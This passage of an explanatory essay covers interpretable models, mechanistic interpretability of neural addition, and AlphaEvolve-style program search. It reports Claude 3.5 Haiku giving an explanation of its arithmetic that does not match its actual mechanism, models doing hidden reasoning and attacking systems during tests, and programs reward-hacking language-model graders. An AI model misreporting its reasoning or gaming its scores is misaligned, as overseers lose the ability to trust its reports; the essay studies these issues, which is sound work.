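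For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that influenced the network. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to explain why the network might label it a Siberian husky and the other why it might label it a flute. The two maps look almost the same, so they don't explain how the network used the highlighted parts to reach either label.

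Explanations can still be useful despite these failures. Rudin concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed a chest X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable", which indicated the type of machine. An attribution method would probably also have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk for asthmatic patients. But the researchers in the 1990s needed to know what *other* dangerous patterns the pneumonia network contained. A GAM lets researchers check every term, whereas attributions explain one prediction at a time and may miss a pattern that affects only a few patients.

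### The Rashomon set

Rudin's advice would be costly if readable models were much less accurate. She calls the idea that they have to be a myth, and supports this with Breiman's finding that very different models can fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. The Rashomon set is the collection of all models that are nearly as good as the best one:

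$$R = \{\,f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon\,\}$$

F contains every model under consideration, L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error someone will tolerate.

If the Rashomon set is large and varied, some of its members are probably simple. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves a version of this under certain assumptions. Suppose every complicated function has a simple one within a certain distance of it, as a jagged curve has a smooth one running through it. If the set contains a complicated function and everything within that distance of it, it also contains the simple function.

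*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains why the set is often large. Two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, so no model can predict perfectly, and many models are about equally accurate. Breiman had concluded that accuracy requires complexity. Rudin thinks he was misled because the simple models of his day were straight-line formulas and decision trees that computers could not yet optimise.

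Nobody can list the whole set for most kinds of model, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb that the set is probably large if very different methods perform similarly. The five methods in the pneumonia table meet this condition, since their scores differ by less than 0.015. The other pneumonia dataset, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77, does not clearly meet it. Caruana and colleagues did not report a GAM for that dataset, so a readable model might still have matched the network.

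The argument implies that a simple model should exist, but that model can still be wrong, as the logistic regression with the asthma rule was. A large Rashomon set also makes it easier to correct a model without losing much accuracy. Flattening the age curve changed the pneumonia model's overall accuracy by only 0.0004, so the two versions performed almost equally well on the data, and the physician could choose the safer one.

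### Where readable models keep up

Rudin's explanation also implies that readable models should fall behind on tasks with little noise, since noise is what makes simple and complicated models equally accurate. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, for example. She accepts that very complex networks dominate image recognition and language for this reason. For images, she proposes networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they were built from. But ordinary neural network layers still calculate the similarities, so a user can see which parts were matched without knowing what makes two parts score as similar.

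Chess may belong in the same group, since Stockfish's hand-written evaluation was also a sum of readable terms and lost clearly to a neural network.

Readable models can also do poorly on tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose accuracy when the outcome depends on many inputs acting together. An extreme example is a lamp that lights only when an odd number of three switches are on. If the switches are set at random, knowing the positions of any two doesn't help predict whether the lamp is lit, so a GAM whose terms each use at most two inputs can do no better than guess.

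Recent comparisons give mixed support to the claim that accuracy need not suffer. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared 16 methods on 51 carefully chosen datasets. One was the explainable boosting machine, a current version of Caruana's GAM with pairs. After tuning, and averaging several versions of each method, some of the results were:

| Method | Elo | Average gap to the best method |
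|---|---|---|
| RealMLP, a neural network | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 1532 | 8.3% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 30.6% |

The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset. Based on the Elo scores, the neural network would beat the readable model on about 83 percent of datasets. The readable model is still much closer to the top than linear regression, as Rudin would expect. Some of the tasks, such as predicting the strength of concrete from its ingredients, are also less noisy than predicting medical outcomes.

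Large pretrained models have since widened the gap. TabPFN-3, a network trained only on artificial tables, takes a whole dataset as input and predicts the missing outcomes without further training. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that it outperforms every other single model on TabArena, including tuned ones.

Medical data look more favourable to Rudin. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used ten methods to identify people who had had a heart attack among 442,067 respondents to an American health survey. All ten had AUCs between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The explainable boosting machine, a readable model, scored 0.8430 and made its predictions in a tenth of a second. The best pretrained model scored 0.8440 but took about 19 minutes.

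The choice of inputs mattered far more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had reported AUCs of about 0.89, but their inputs included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and whether the person had received a chest scan, both of which often result from a heart attack. Removing those two inputs lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also edited their readable model, because it detected 89 percent of the men's heart attacks but only 75 percent of the women's. Deleting every term that involved sex left a gap of about four percentage points, since other inputs partly stood in for sex. A further adjustment for each group reduced the gap to one point. Deleting an asthma term could likewise leave part of its effect in place, if terms such as chronic lung disease carry it. But the repair did not require a readable model, because separate thresholds for men and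 women closed the gap equally well in a black-box model.

With few patients, a flexible readable model can be the worst choice. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risks he knew. With only 200 patients, a GAM with smooth curves did worst of all, and its predictions were off by four to five percentage points on average. TabPFN-3.5 and a cautious form of logistic regression were about equally close to the true risks in 44 of 48 main scenarios, and TabPFN-3.5 was closer in the other four. However, his margin for "equal" was so wide that in 12 scenarios even a perfect model would have counted as no better than logistic regression.

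Finding a good readable model also takes work. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression usually predicted numbers best. For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient dies, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties did not reliably indicate which to choose. Methods that search for very short models took much longer to train.

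Some researchers now use pretrained models to produce readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which estimates all the curves of a GAM in a single pass, so a doctor could inspect them as before. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (2026) instead uses a pretrained network to help produce a short formula for each prediction. A doctor could read the formula for a particular patient, but would have no single asthma graph to find and correct.

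## Addition: reading an algorithm out of a neural network

The pneumonia researchers rejected their neural network because they could not find out which other rules it had learned. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to find out by reverse engineering a trained network, which means working out the algorithm that its weights carry out. Addition is a good test of how much they can work out, because the right answers are known but the network may have learned to add in a way that schools don't teach.

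### Adding on a clock with 113 hours

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, and on a clock with 113 hours, 50 + 80 is 17. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives each possible answer a score. Its layer sizes imply about 227,000 weights. It receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so at the start of training 50 is no closer to 51 than to 7.

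The researchers trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorised those and did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. The network could not have answered the unseen sums from memorised answers, so it must have learned some method.

The method is to turn numbers into angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes

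$$\theta_k(a) = 360^\circ \times \frac{k\,a}{113}$$

Adding two angles then adds the two numbers, and a full turn has no effect, just as adding 113 has none. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, ignoring full turns, the number 50 is at 70.1 degrees and 80 is at 328.1. These add up to 398.2 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 38.2 degrees, which is the angle for 17, or 130 minus 113.

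The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

For 50 and 80 this gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 38.2 degrees. A matching formula gives the sine. The last layer then scores every candidate answer c by how well its angles match:

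$$S(c) = \sum_k \cos\theta_k(a+b-c)$$

For the right answer, all five cosines are 1 and the score is 5. A single frequency would leave near-ties. At frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because eight steps of that size come very close to a whole number of turns. But frequencies 35 and 52 count against it, and with all five counted equally, 25 scores only 1.4. (The real network gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

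### Removing the parts the explanation leaves out

Signals measured inside the network closely match the trigonometric formula. Nanda and colleagues found ten input signals to the last layer, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the formula accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variation in each. They measured one signal as 44.6 cos x cos y − 43.6 sin x sin y, where the formula requires the two coefficients to be equal in size.

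They then changed the network to match their explanation and measured the loss, which is lower when the network gives the right answer a higher probability. Giving all 113 possible answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units with short trigonometric formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten signals | 0.00000012 |
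| Remove the ten signals and keep everything else | 5.27 |

Removing the parts of the network that the explanation covers makes it perform worse than guessing, while removing everything else makes it slightly better. Few explanations of a neural network pass both tests. In the studies of GraphCast's cyclone features, switching a feature off changed the predicted storm, which meets only a version of the first test, and nobody could remove the rest of the network and still get a forecast.

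Knowing the mechanism also let Nanda and colleagues detect learning that accuracy tests had missed. They measured how much the network relied on its five frequencies at each stage of training. The trigonometric method formed gradually between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, while the loss on unseen sums hardly changed. The sudden jump in accuracy came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The researchers could track this only because they had identified the frequencies from the finished network, and they say they still cannot predict when a jump will come.

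Researchers still only partly understand how the network's layers carry out the multiplications in the formula. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, the 2023 study could not isolate this computation. Other researchers have since found that some small transformers use a different method, now known as Pizza, while the first method is known as Clock. Pizza takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the dial and doubles its angle. For example, halfway between two o'clock and four o'clock is three o'clock, and doubling that gives six. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single, more abstract algorithm behind such solutions. So even for a network this small, the description of its algorithm depends on the training run and on the level of detail required.

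### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

A commercial language model learns to add as a by-product of predicting text. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most of its hidden units take part in many unrelated tasks, so reading them one by one reveals little. The researchers instead used a method they describe in a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*:

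1. Train a more readable substitute for the model's hidden units. It has 30 million features, few of them active at once, as in a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what the units pass on to later layers.
2. Run the substitute on one prompt. Copy the original model's attention, which moves information between words, and add a correction wherever the substitute's numbers differ from the original's.
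3. Calculate how strongly each active feature influences later features and the answer. Draw the result as an attribution graph, with features as points and influences as arrows, and delete the weak ones.
4. Label the features by looking at the texts in which they are active, and group similar ones together.
5. Return to the original model, suppress or swap a group of features, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

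For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. In the first, which estimated the size of the answer, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which found the last digit, a feature for one number ending in 6 and the other in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The model has apparently memorised the table of one-digit sums, as most people have. But no step in the graph carries a one, so the size estimate has to account for the carry by being accurate enough to tell 95 from 85. If the estimate fell below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85.

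The same last-digit feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. One such text cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model has to supply the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed to 1998. They made this change in the original model, so the result is good evidence that the feature looks up last digits there and isn't an artefact of the substitute.

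The method has large gaps, which the researchers acknowledge. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The corrections in step 2 have no interpretation. Because the method copies the model's attention, the graph cannot show why the model attends to one number and not another. It is still unknown how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

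### The model's own explanation

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The researchers traced the calculation of 95 again within this longer conversation and found the same features as before.

The reply describes a correct way to add, but not the way the model added. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns the two skills separately. It learns to explain addition by imitating its training text, in which people describe the school method. It learns to add because training adjusts the weights towards right answers, using whatever method produces them. Nothing in this process makes the explanation match the method the model uses.

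This was one conversation, and the researchers had told the model to answer in one word. A model that writes out the sum column by column before answering can use the digits it has written, so its explanation may be more accurate. But the example is enough to rule out recovering a learned algorithm simply by asking the model for it. It also clearly illustrates Rudin's objection to after-the-fact explanations, since a user who checked the model's explanation against its answer would find nothing wrong.

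### Waves or rules

Researchers who have looked inside other language models disagree about what kind of mechanism the models use to add. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which have 6 to 8 billion weights, on all sums of two numbers below 100. They concluded that the models use a form of the Clock method.

They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix. On the circle that repeats every 10, the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. Adding these angles gives 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the sum is at 342 degrees, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, compared with 36 degrees on the circle that repeats every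 10, so a small error here could turn 95 into 94 or 96.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity at that number with its activity for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 8.34 points. Inserting only the nine values that describe the helix raised it by 7.21, and using a nine-term polynomial instead raised it by 3.09. Roughly, layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But the researchers could not find the step that combines two helices into one, which was also missing from the account of the small network.

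Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They found that arithmetic depends on a small part of each network, and that in the later layers of Llama3-8B about 200 hidden units per layer are enough. Each unit seems to follow a narrow rule. One is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it raises the score of 158 along with those of many wrong answers. Other units raise the scores of other sets of answers that include 158, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. They call this a "bag of heuristics", neither a proper algorithm nor a memorised list.

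They could match 91 percent of the most important units to a rule. A high figure was easier to reach because they drew up the types of rule by looking at the units, and counted a match when the prompts that activated a unit most strongly overlapped with the rule's prompts by more than 60 percent. Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence has a similar weakness. When they replaced the inputs of GPT-J's most important units with fitted waves, the model kept only about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

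The two descriptions may partly cover the same units. A wave with a period of 10 peaks whenever the sum has a certain last digit, and a wave with a period of 100 peaks over one broad range of sums. Someone looking for rules would record the first as "ends in 5" and the second as "is roughly between 80 and 110". Nikankin and colleagues accept that wave-like features exist but think they are part of something more complex, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say that Clock could be one method among several. The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also look like a mixture, with a rough estimate of size and a memorised table for the last digit.

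The disagreement matters for predicting which sums GPT-J will get wrong. A perfect Clock would get every sum right, but GPT-J got only 80.5 percent of these two-digit sums right. It could be running a good algorithm imprecisely, or its rules could have gaps, and these two faults would cause errors on different sums.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer evidence for imprecision in a harder task. They gave the model Qwen3-4B sums of three ten-digit numbers, which it answers from left to right. To write a digit, it must already know the carry from the columns it has not yet written. The researchers found that its internal activity tracks a continuous version of the carry:

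$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the hundreds digit depends on columns that add up to 14 and 11, so Φ is 1.51, the carry is 1 and the digit is 6. An error of 0.3 in the model's estimate of Φ would not change this digit. If Φ were 1.98, an error of 0.03 would be enough to make the digit one too high. The model's mistakes cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

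This partial knowledge of the mechanism helps predict which sums the model is more likely to get wrong. Wen and colleagues also used it to detect and correct many errors as the model wrote. But they treat the error in Φ as random noise. A network given the same prompt computes essentially the same numbers each time, so the "noise" stands for a part of the computation that nobody has explained. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

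### What made the small network readable

The 2023 network was small, it did one thing, and mathematicians already understood the task. Each of these helped in a different way.

The network was small enough for the researchers to examine every hidden unit and test every possible input. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced GPT-J to about 1 percent of its units, but that still left 4,587, and the reduced model completed only 80 percent of the prompts. The 2023 study also took a great deal of manual work, and a larger network would require more.

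The addition network had only one task, so nothing else competed for space. In a language model the features overlap, as they probably do in GraphCast. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that this overlap would cause problems even if researchers had a perfect list of features. Two features that never occur together can still have a strong connection because they share limited space. Someone reading the weights like a computer program would mistake that connection for part of the algorithm.

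Knowing the answer helped researchers recognise the algorithm. Addition modulo 113 is equivalent to rotation, so they could immediately make sense of the sines and cosines in the weights. In the orbit experiments, too, the people who found the force inside a network already knew what to look for. Arithmetic in a language model also has a known answer, but it is not small or separate from the model's other computation. Researchers have recovered parts of the method and disagree about how to describe them. GraphCast meets none of these three conditions, and researchers have labelled some of its features but have not found an algorithm.

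A less obvious condition is that the network must also contain something simple to find. Nanda and colleagues report that their networks did not grok without the penalty on large weights or some similar restraint. A network taken from the 1,000th pass would have got all its training sums right, but a perfect account of it would have been little more than a list of memorised answers.

### Two laboratories change course

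Neel Nanda, who led the 2023 study, later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he and seven colleagues announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress by results on test tasks. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead" because he sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what advanced AI models are thinking.

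Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar move. It had aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and describe how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text are improving. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

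Lindsey argues that this work is urgent as well as difficult. Engineers have mostly watched for bad behaviour by reading what models write, including their written reasoning. Newer models do more of their work without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Models have also attacked real computer systems during tests, and investigators want to know what led to each incident. For that, they need a reliable answer to a particular question rather than a full algorithm.

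One reason to keep pursuing the older goal is that the new one may crowd it out. A forum post, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that interpretability methods must now compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't examine the model's internals. Research then survives if it scores well, whether or not it improves anyone's understanding. The post also objects that a tool that puts internal activity into words can produce false descriptions, and that nobody can trace which part of the activity produced the words. This worry is reasonable, since Claude 3.5 Haiku's fluent account of carrying the one was wrong about the mechanism. The researchers knew that only because they had traced part of the mechanism by other means.

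The objection does not show that large models can be fully reverse engineered, and the addition studies give little reason to expect this soon. But the studies do suggest that researchers need to check practical tools against some cases whose mechanisms are independently known, and they can get such cases from small networks. Anthropic has continued some of this work. To study misleading connections, Turner and colleagues trained a network in 2026 that has one layer, like the network that learned to add modulo 113.

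## Data-centre scheduling: a machine-found formula instead of a network

When Google needed a better rule for placing jobs on the machines in its data centres, it had language models write candidate rules as code and kept the one that worked best, a formula with four terms. This avoided the need to work backwards from a network's weights, as researchers had to do to find out how a network adds.

### Idle processors and full memory

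Every job in a Google data centre needs some processing power and some memory, and a program called Borg chooses a machine for it. Suppose a machine has 40 processor cores and 20 GB of memory free, and Borg gives it a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB, leaving 36 cores but only 4 GB. If most jobs need more memory than that, the cores sit idle. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) call such leftovers stranded resources.

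Borg used hand-written rules to choose machines. According to Google DeepMind's *MuZero, AlphaZero, and AlphaDev* (2023), these were a compromise meant to suit every data centre, because no set of hand-written rules could cover all the changing mixes of jobs. Google DeepMind also applied AlphaZero, its game-playing program, to the problem, and in experiments it cut the proportion of underused hardware by up to 19 percent.

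### How AlphaEvolve searches for a program

The rule that Google adopted came from an early version of AlphaEvolve, a system that improves programs by trial and selection:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the part that may change and writes a function that scores the results. For Borg, the search started from the existing rule. The score came from a simulator of Google's data centres, which used past snapshots of jobs and machines.
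2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier programs from a database and puts them into a prompt, along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes a change to the code.
4. The scoring function runs the changed program.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score. Later prompts draw mostly on the best programs, but also on some different ones, so that the search does not get stuck.

Symbolic regression uses a similar loop but makes random changes, whereas AlphaEvolve's language models make changes that a programmer might try.

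### Reading the formula

Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

$$S = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives. For a job that needs 4 cores and 16 GB, three machines might compare as follows:

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | c | m | Score |
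|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| B | 40 | 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| C | 40 | 20 GB | 0.1 | 0.8 | −9.0 |

Machine C, where the job would strand 36 cores, comes last by a wide margin because of the two fractions, which add up to 2 when c equals m and to more when c and m differ. Machines therefore score well if the job would use up their processors and memory evenly. B beats A because of the terms c and m, which are smaller for B because the job takes a smaller share of the free resources on an emptier machine.

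The formula also shows that the preference for balance is stronger than the preference for spare room. A job can take at most all of a machine's free capacity, so c + m never exceeds 2. Once one share is about 3.7 times the other, the machine scores worse than any perfectly balanced machine, however full the balanced one is.

An engineer can also see that processors and memory count equally, since swapping c and m changes nothing, and that a job requesting no memory would make the program divide by zero. The engineer still has to check the variable names, even in a program this short, because the published code calls c and m "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", which suggest what the job leaves over, although they are the shares it takes.

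### Why Google did not use a network

The new rule beat the old one on recent data that the search had not used, so Google introduced it in all its data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity, which matches the result from the simulator. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

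Google had considered deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Novikov and colleagues say they preferred AlphaEvolve because its code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, so by their account Google did not have to give up performance for readability.

However, they give no figures for the network. The AlphaZero trials do not settle the matter, because their 19 percent was the largest cut in the underused part of the hardware, whereas the 0.7 percent is an average share of all computing. If 4 percent of capacity were underused, cutting that by 19 percent would recover about 0.8 percent of the total.

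The formula can do little harm because it only ranks machines that Borg has already found to be available and able to run the job. A bad score can waste capacity, but it cannot put a job on a machine that is unable to run it. This protection comes from Borg's design, not the formula's readability, and would apply equally to a neural network. Readability helps when a placement looks odd, because an engineer can trace it to two numbers.

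The task also suits a short formula because the rule has only four inputs, which don't include how long a job will run. Google researchers have taken another approach to placing virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share real ones. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) describes their scheduler, LAVA, which repeatedly predicts how long each virtual machine will last.

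### Evolved programs against networks

Other researchers have compared evolved programs with neural networks directly, mostly on simple control tasks. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, used two games, Lunar Lander and Car Racing. Their system also shows the language model pictures of what each program did, so that it can see what went wrong. They compared the programs with networks trained by PPO, a standard method of deep reinforcement learning. The average scores over five runs were:

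| Task | Evolved program | PPO network |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, training cases | 1.090 | 1.032 |
| Lunar Lander, new cases | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Car Racing, training tracks | 98.1 | 99.2 |
| Car Racing, new tracks | 96.4 | 94.5 |

The programs and the networks are about equal, but the search for programs began with simple working programs and a language model that could already write code, while the networks began with random weights. Without the starting programs, the same language model reached only 0.667 on Lunar Lander, although a newer one reached 1.013.

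Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code Evolution for Control*, found a more mixed result on Lunar Lander. Their best program landed successfully 70 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a PPO network, but the network was clearly ahead on average reward, 214 to 144. They scored programs on ten landings each, so the difference in success may be a single landing.

The program has 59 lines, and its main idea is easy to follow. It fires the main engine if the craft is falling faster than a set limit, which is 1.0 high up, 0.5 lower down and 0.2 near the ground. An engineer who wanted gentler landings would know which number to change, whereas the network has about 10,000 weights and no such setting.

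There is less evidence about how well people understand these programs. Twenty computer science graduate students who reviewed Hu and colleagues' programs said they could understand the code and that the comments helped. Asking them to predict what a program would do in a new situation would be a better test. Language models also write the comments, which can be clear but wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers was.

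### Turning a network's choices into formulas

A network can also be a source of ideas for a formula. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a program that looks for a hidden string of n zeros and ones. Each guess reveals only how many digits are right. The program makes altered copies of its best guess, then mixes the best copy with the original in several ways. It has four settings, including the numbers of copies and mixtures, and their best values change as the guess improves.

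Theorists had already proposed a rule. If f digits are right, make this many copies and the same number of mixtures:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{n-f}}$$

When 990 of 1,000 digits are right, the theorists' rule gives ten copies and ten mixtures. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to choose all four settings, then plotted the choices. Until about 95 percent of the digits were right, the networks usually made only one copy. They also made roughly twice as many mixtures as the theorists' rule gives. The researchers wrote these patterns as short formulas and let a tuning program adjust the numbers. The program changed the multiplier for mixtures from 2 to 4.9, which gives 49 mixtures in the example.

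| Method | Guesses per digit |
|---|---|
| Theorists' rule | 6.9 |
| Networks, for 1,000 to 2,000 digits | 5.0 to 5.4 |
| Formulas written by hand | 5.0 |
| Formulas after tuning | 4.7 |

The formulas did at least as well as the networks that inspired them, as happened with the law of gravity. They also worked on strings of 40,000 digits, whereas the researchers had to train a new network for each length.

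But the formulas do not capture everything the networks do. At some lengths, the networks altered the copies heavily at first, then lightly, then heavily again. A formula with this pattern did slightly worse, so the researchers left it out. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another does not apply, because the formulas replace the networks. The networks were also unusually easy to turn into formulas, because their only input was the number of correct digits and the theorists' rule supplied the formulas' general form.

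### What the score leaves out

Program search keeps the programs that score well, so any mistake in the scoring ends up in the program. A search that scored programs on the pneumonia records, for example, would have kept the rule that asthma lowers risk.

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, show what can go wrong when the score is an average. They had Claude Opus 5 write rules for admitting requests to a graphics processor with limited room. The aim was to admit requests of the highest total value, and the baseline was to accept them in order of arrival. They compared the results on streams of real requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud:

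| Score used in the search | Average gain over baseline | Streams where the rule did worse | Average result on the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all streams | 29.8% | 7.5% | 9.2% worse |
| Average over the worst 5% | 12.3% | under 0.01% | 6.0% better |

The code showed why rules chosen for their overall average failed on short streams. They turned down low-value requests to save room for more valuable ones, but the streams ended before those arrived. Karimi and colleagues solved this by scoring each rule on the 5 percent of streams where it did worst relative to the baseline. A rule that improves on the baseline on those streams must also improve on it overall.

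The safer rules had a smaller average gain here, but in a test on packing virtual machines, the new score improved both the average and the worst cases. The statistical guarantees apply only to the kind of workload the researchers tested. Google's 0.7 percent is also an average, so the new rule could still place some groups of jobs worse than the old one did.

Programs can also exploit flaws in the score, which is known as reward hacking. Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* tells AlphaEvolve users to compute the score by a fixed procedure and warns that programs quickly learn to exploit grades given by a language model. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends penalties of 10,000 points or more for programs that fail verification tests. AlphaEvolve cannot be used where nobody can write a reliable automatic score, for example because each candidate needs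 a manual experiment.

### When the program is too long to follow

The formula for Borg is unusually short. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve can develop programs of up to hundreds of lines, compared with 10 to 20 for its predecessor, FunSearch. They suggest having a language model grade programs for simplicity, but Google Cloud's warning about such grades applies here too.

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues ran into this problem in *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), with programs that control the rolling of hot steel. Each search produced dozens of candidates, and the better ones tended to be longer. The best program contained a "conservative" branch that could never run. Nobody could inspect all the programs by hand, so the researchers used formal verification to prove three safety properties for all 174 programs they checked, including that a program never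 rolls the steel thinner than its target.

The best program still failed on 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs, while a simple hand-written controller failed on only two. In one case, the steel was 5.400015 mm thick and the target was 2 mm. The mill could remove at most 3.4 mm in one pass, so the condition for the program's finishing step was missed by 0.000015 mm. The program instead output a cut of 0.5 mm, which the simulated mill ignored because it was under 1 mm. Nothing changed, so the program repeated the same output until time ran out.

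The safety proofs were correct, but nobody had thought to require that the program make progress. The ACAS Xu proofs had the same weakness. Here, though, the researchers could read the program, so they found the exact cause of the failure and wrote a one-line requirement that would have caught it.

Engineers may also accept a design they can read but would not have thought of. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls one of the system's circuit designs "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next AI chips.

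### Why the rule suits Google's jobs

Google's engineers know exactly how the scheduling formula works but know less about its target, the flow of jobs through the data centres. The formula scores emptier machines higher, and it is not obvious why. A machine that a job fills exactly has no stranded resources, yet it scores −4, worse than machines A and B. The baseline that Karimi and colleagues used for packing virtual machines does the opposite and picks the machine that the new arrival fills most.

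Perhaps filling machines too early leaves many small gaps that later jobs cannot use. Novikov and colleagues describe the formula as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, but do not explain this preference. If the mix of jobs changed, engineers could not tell from the formula alone whether it was still a good choice. They could investigate by removing c + m from the formula and rerunning the simulator. Such an experiment would be much harder to design for a network whose weights have no separate meaning.

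## When is it justified to replace analysis with a learned model?

Google adopted its scheduling formula because it did well in tests, without a full explanation of why it suits the company's jobs. People in medicine have long disagreed about when such tests are enough and when someone should also know why a model works, and the same disagreement has arisen more recently in philosophy, science and law.

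### Intellectual debt

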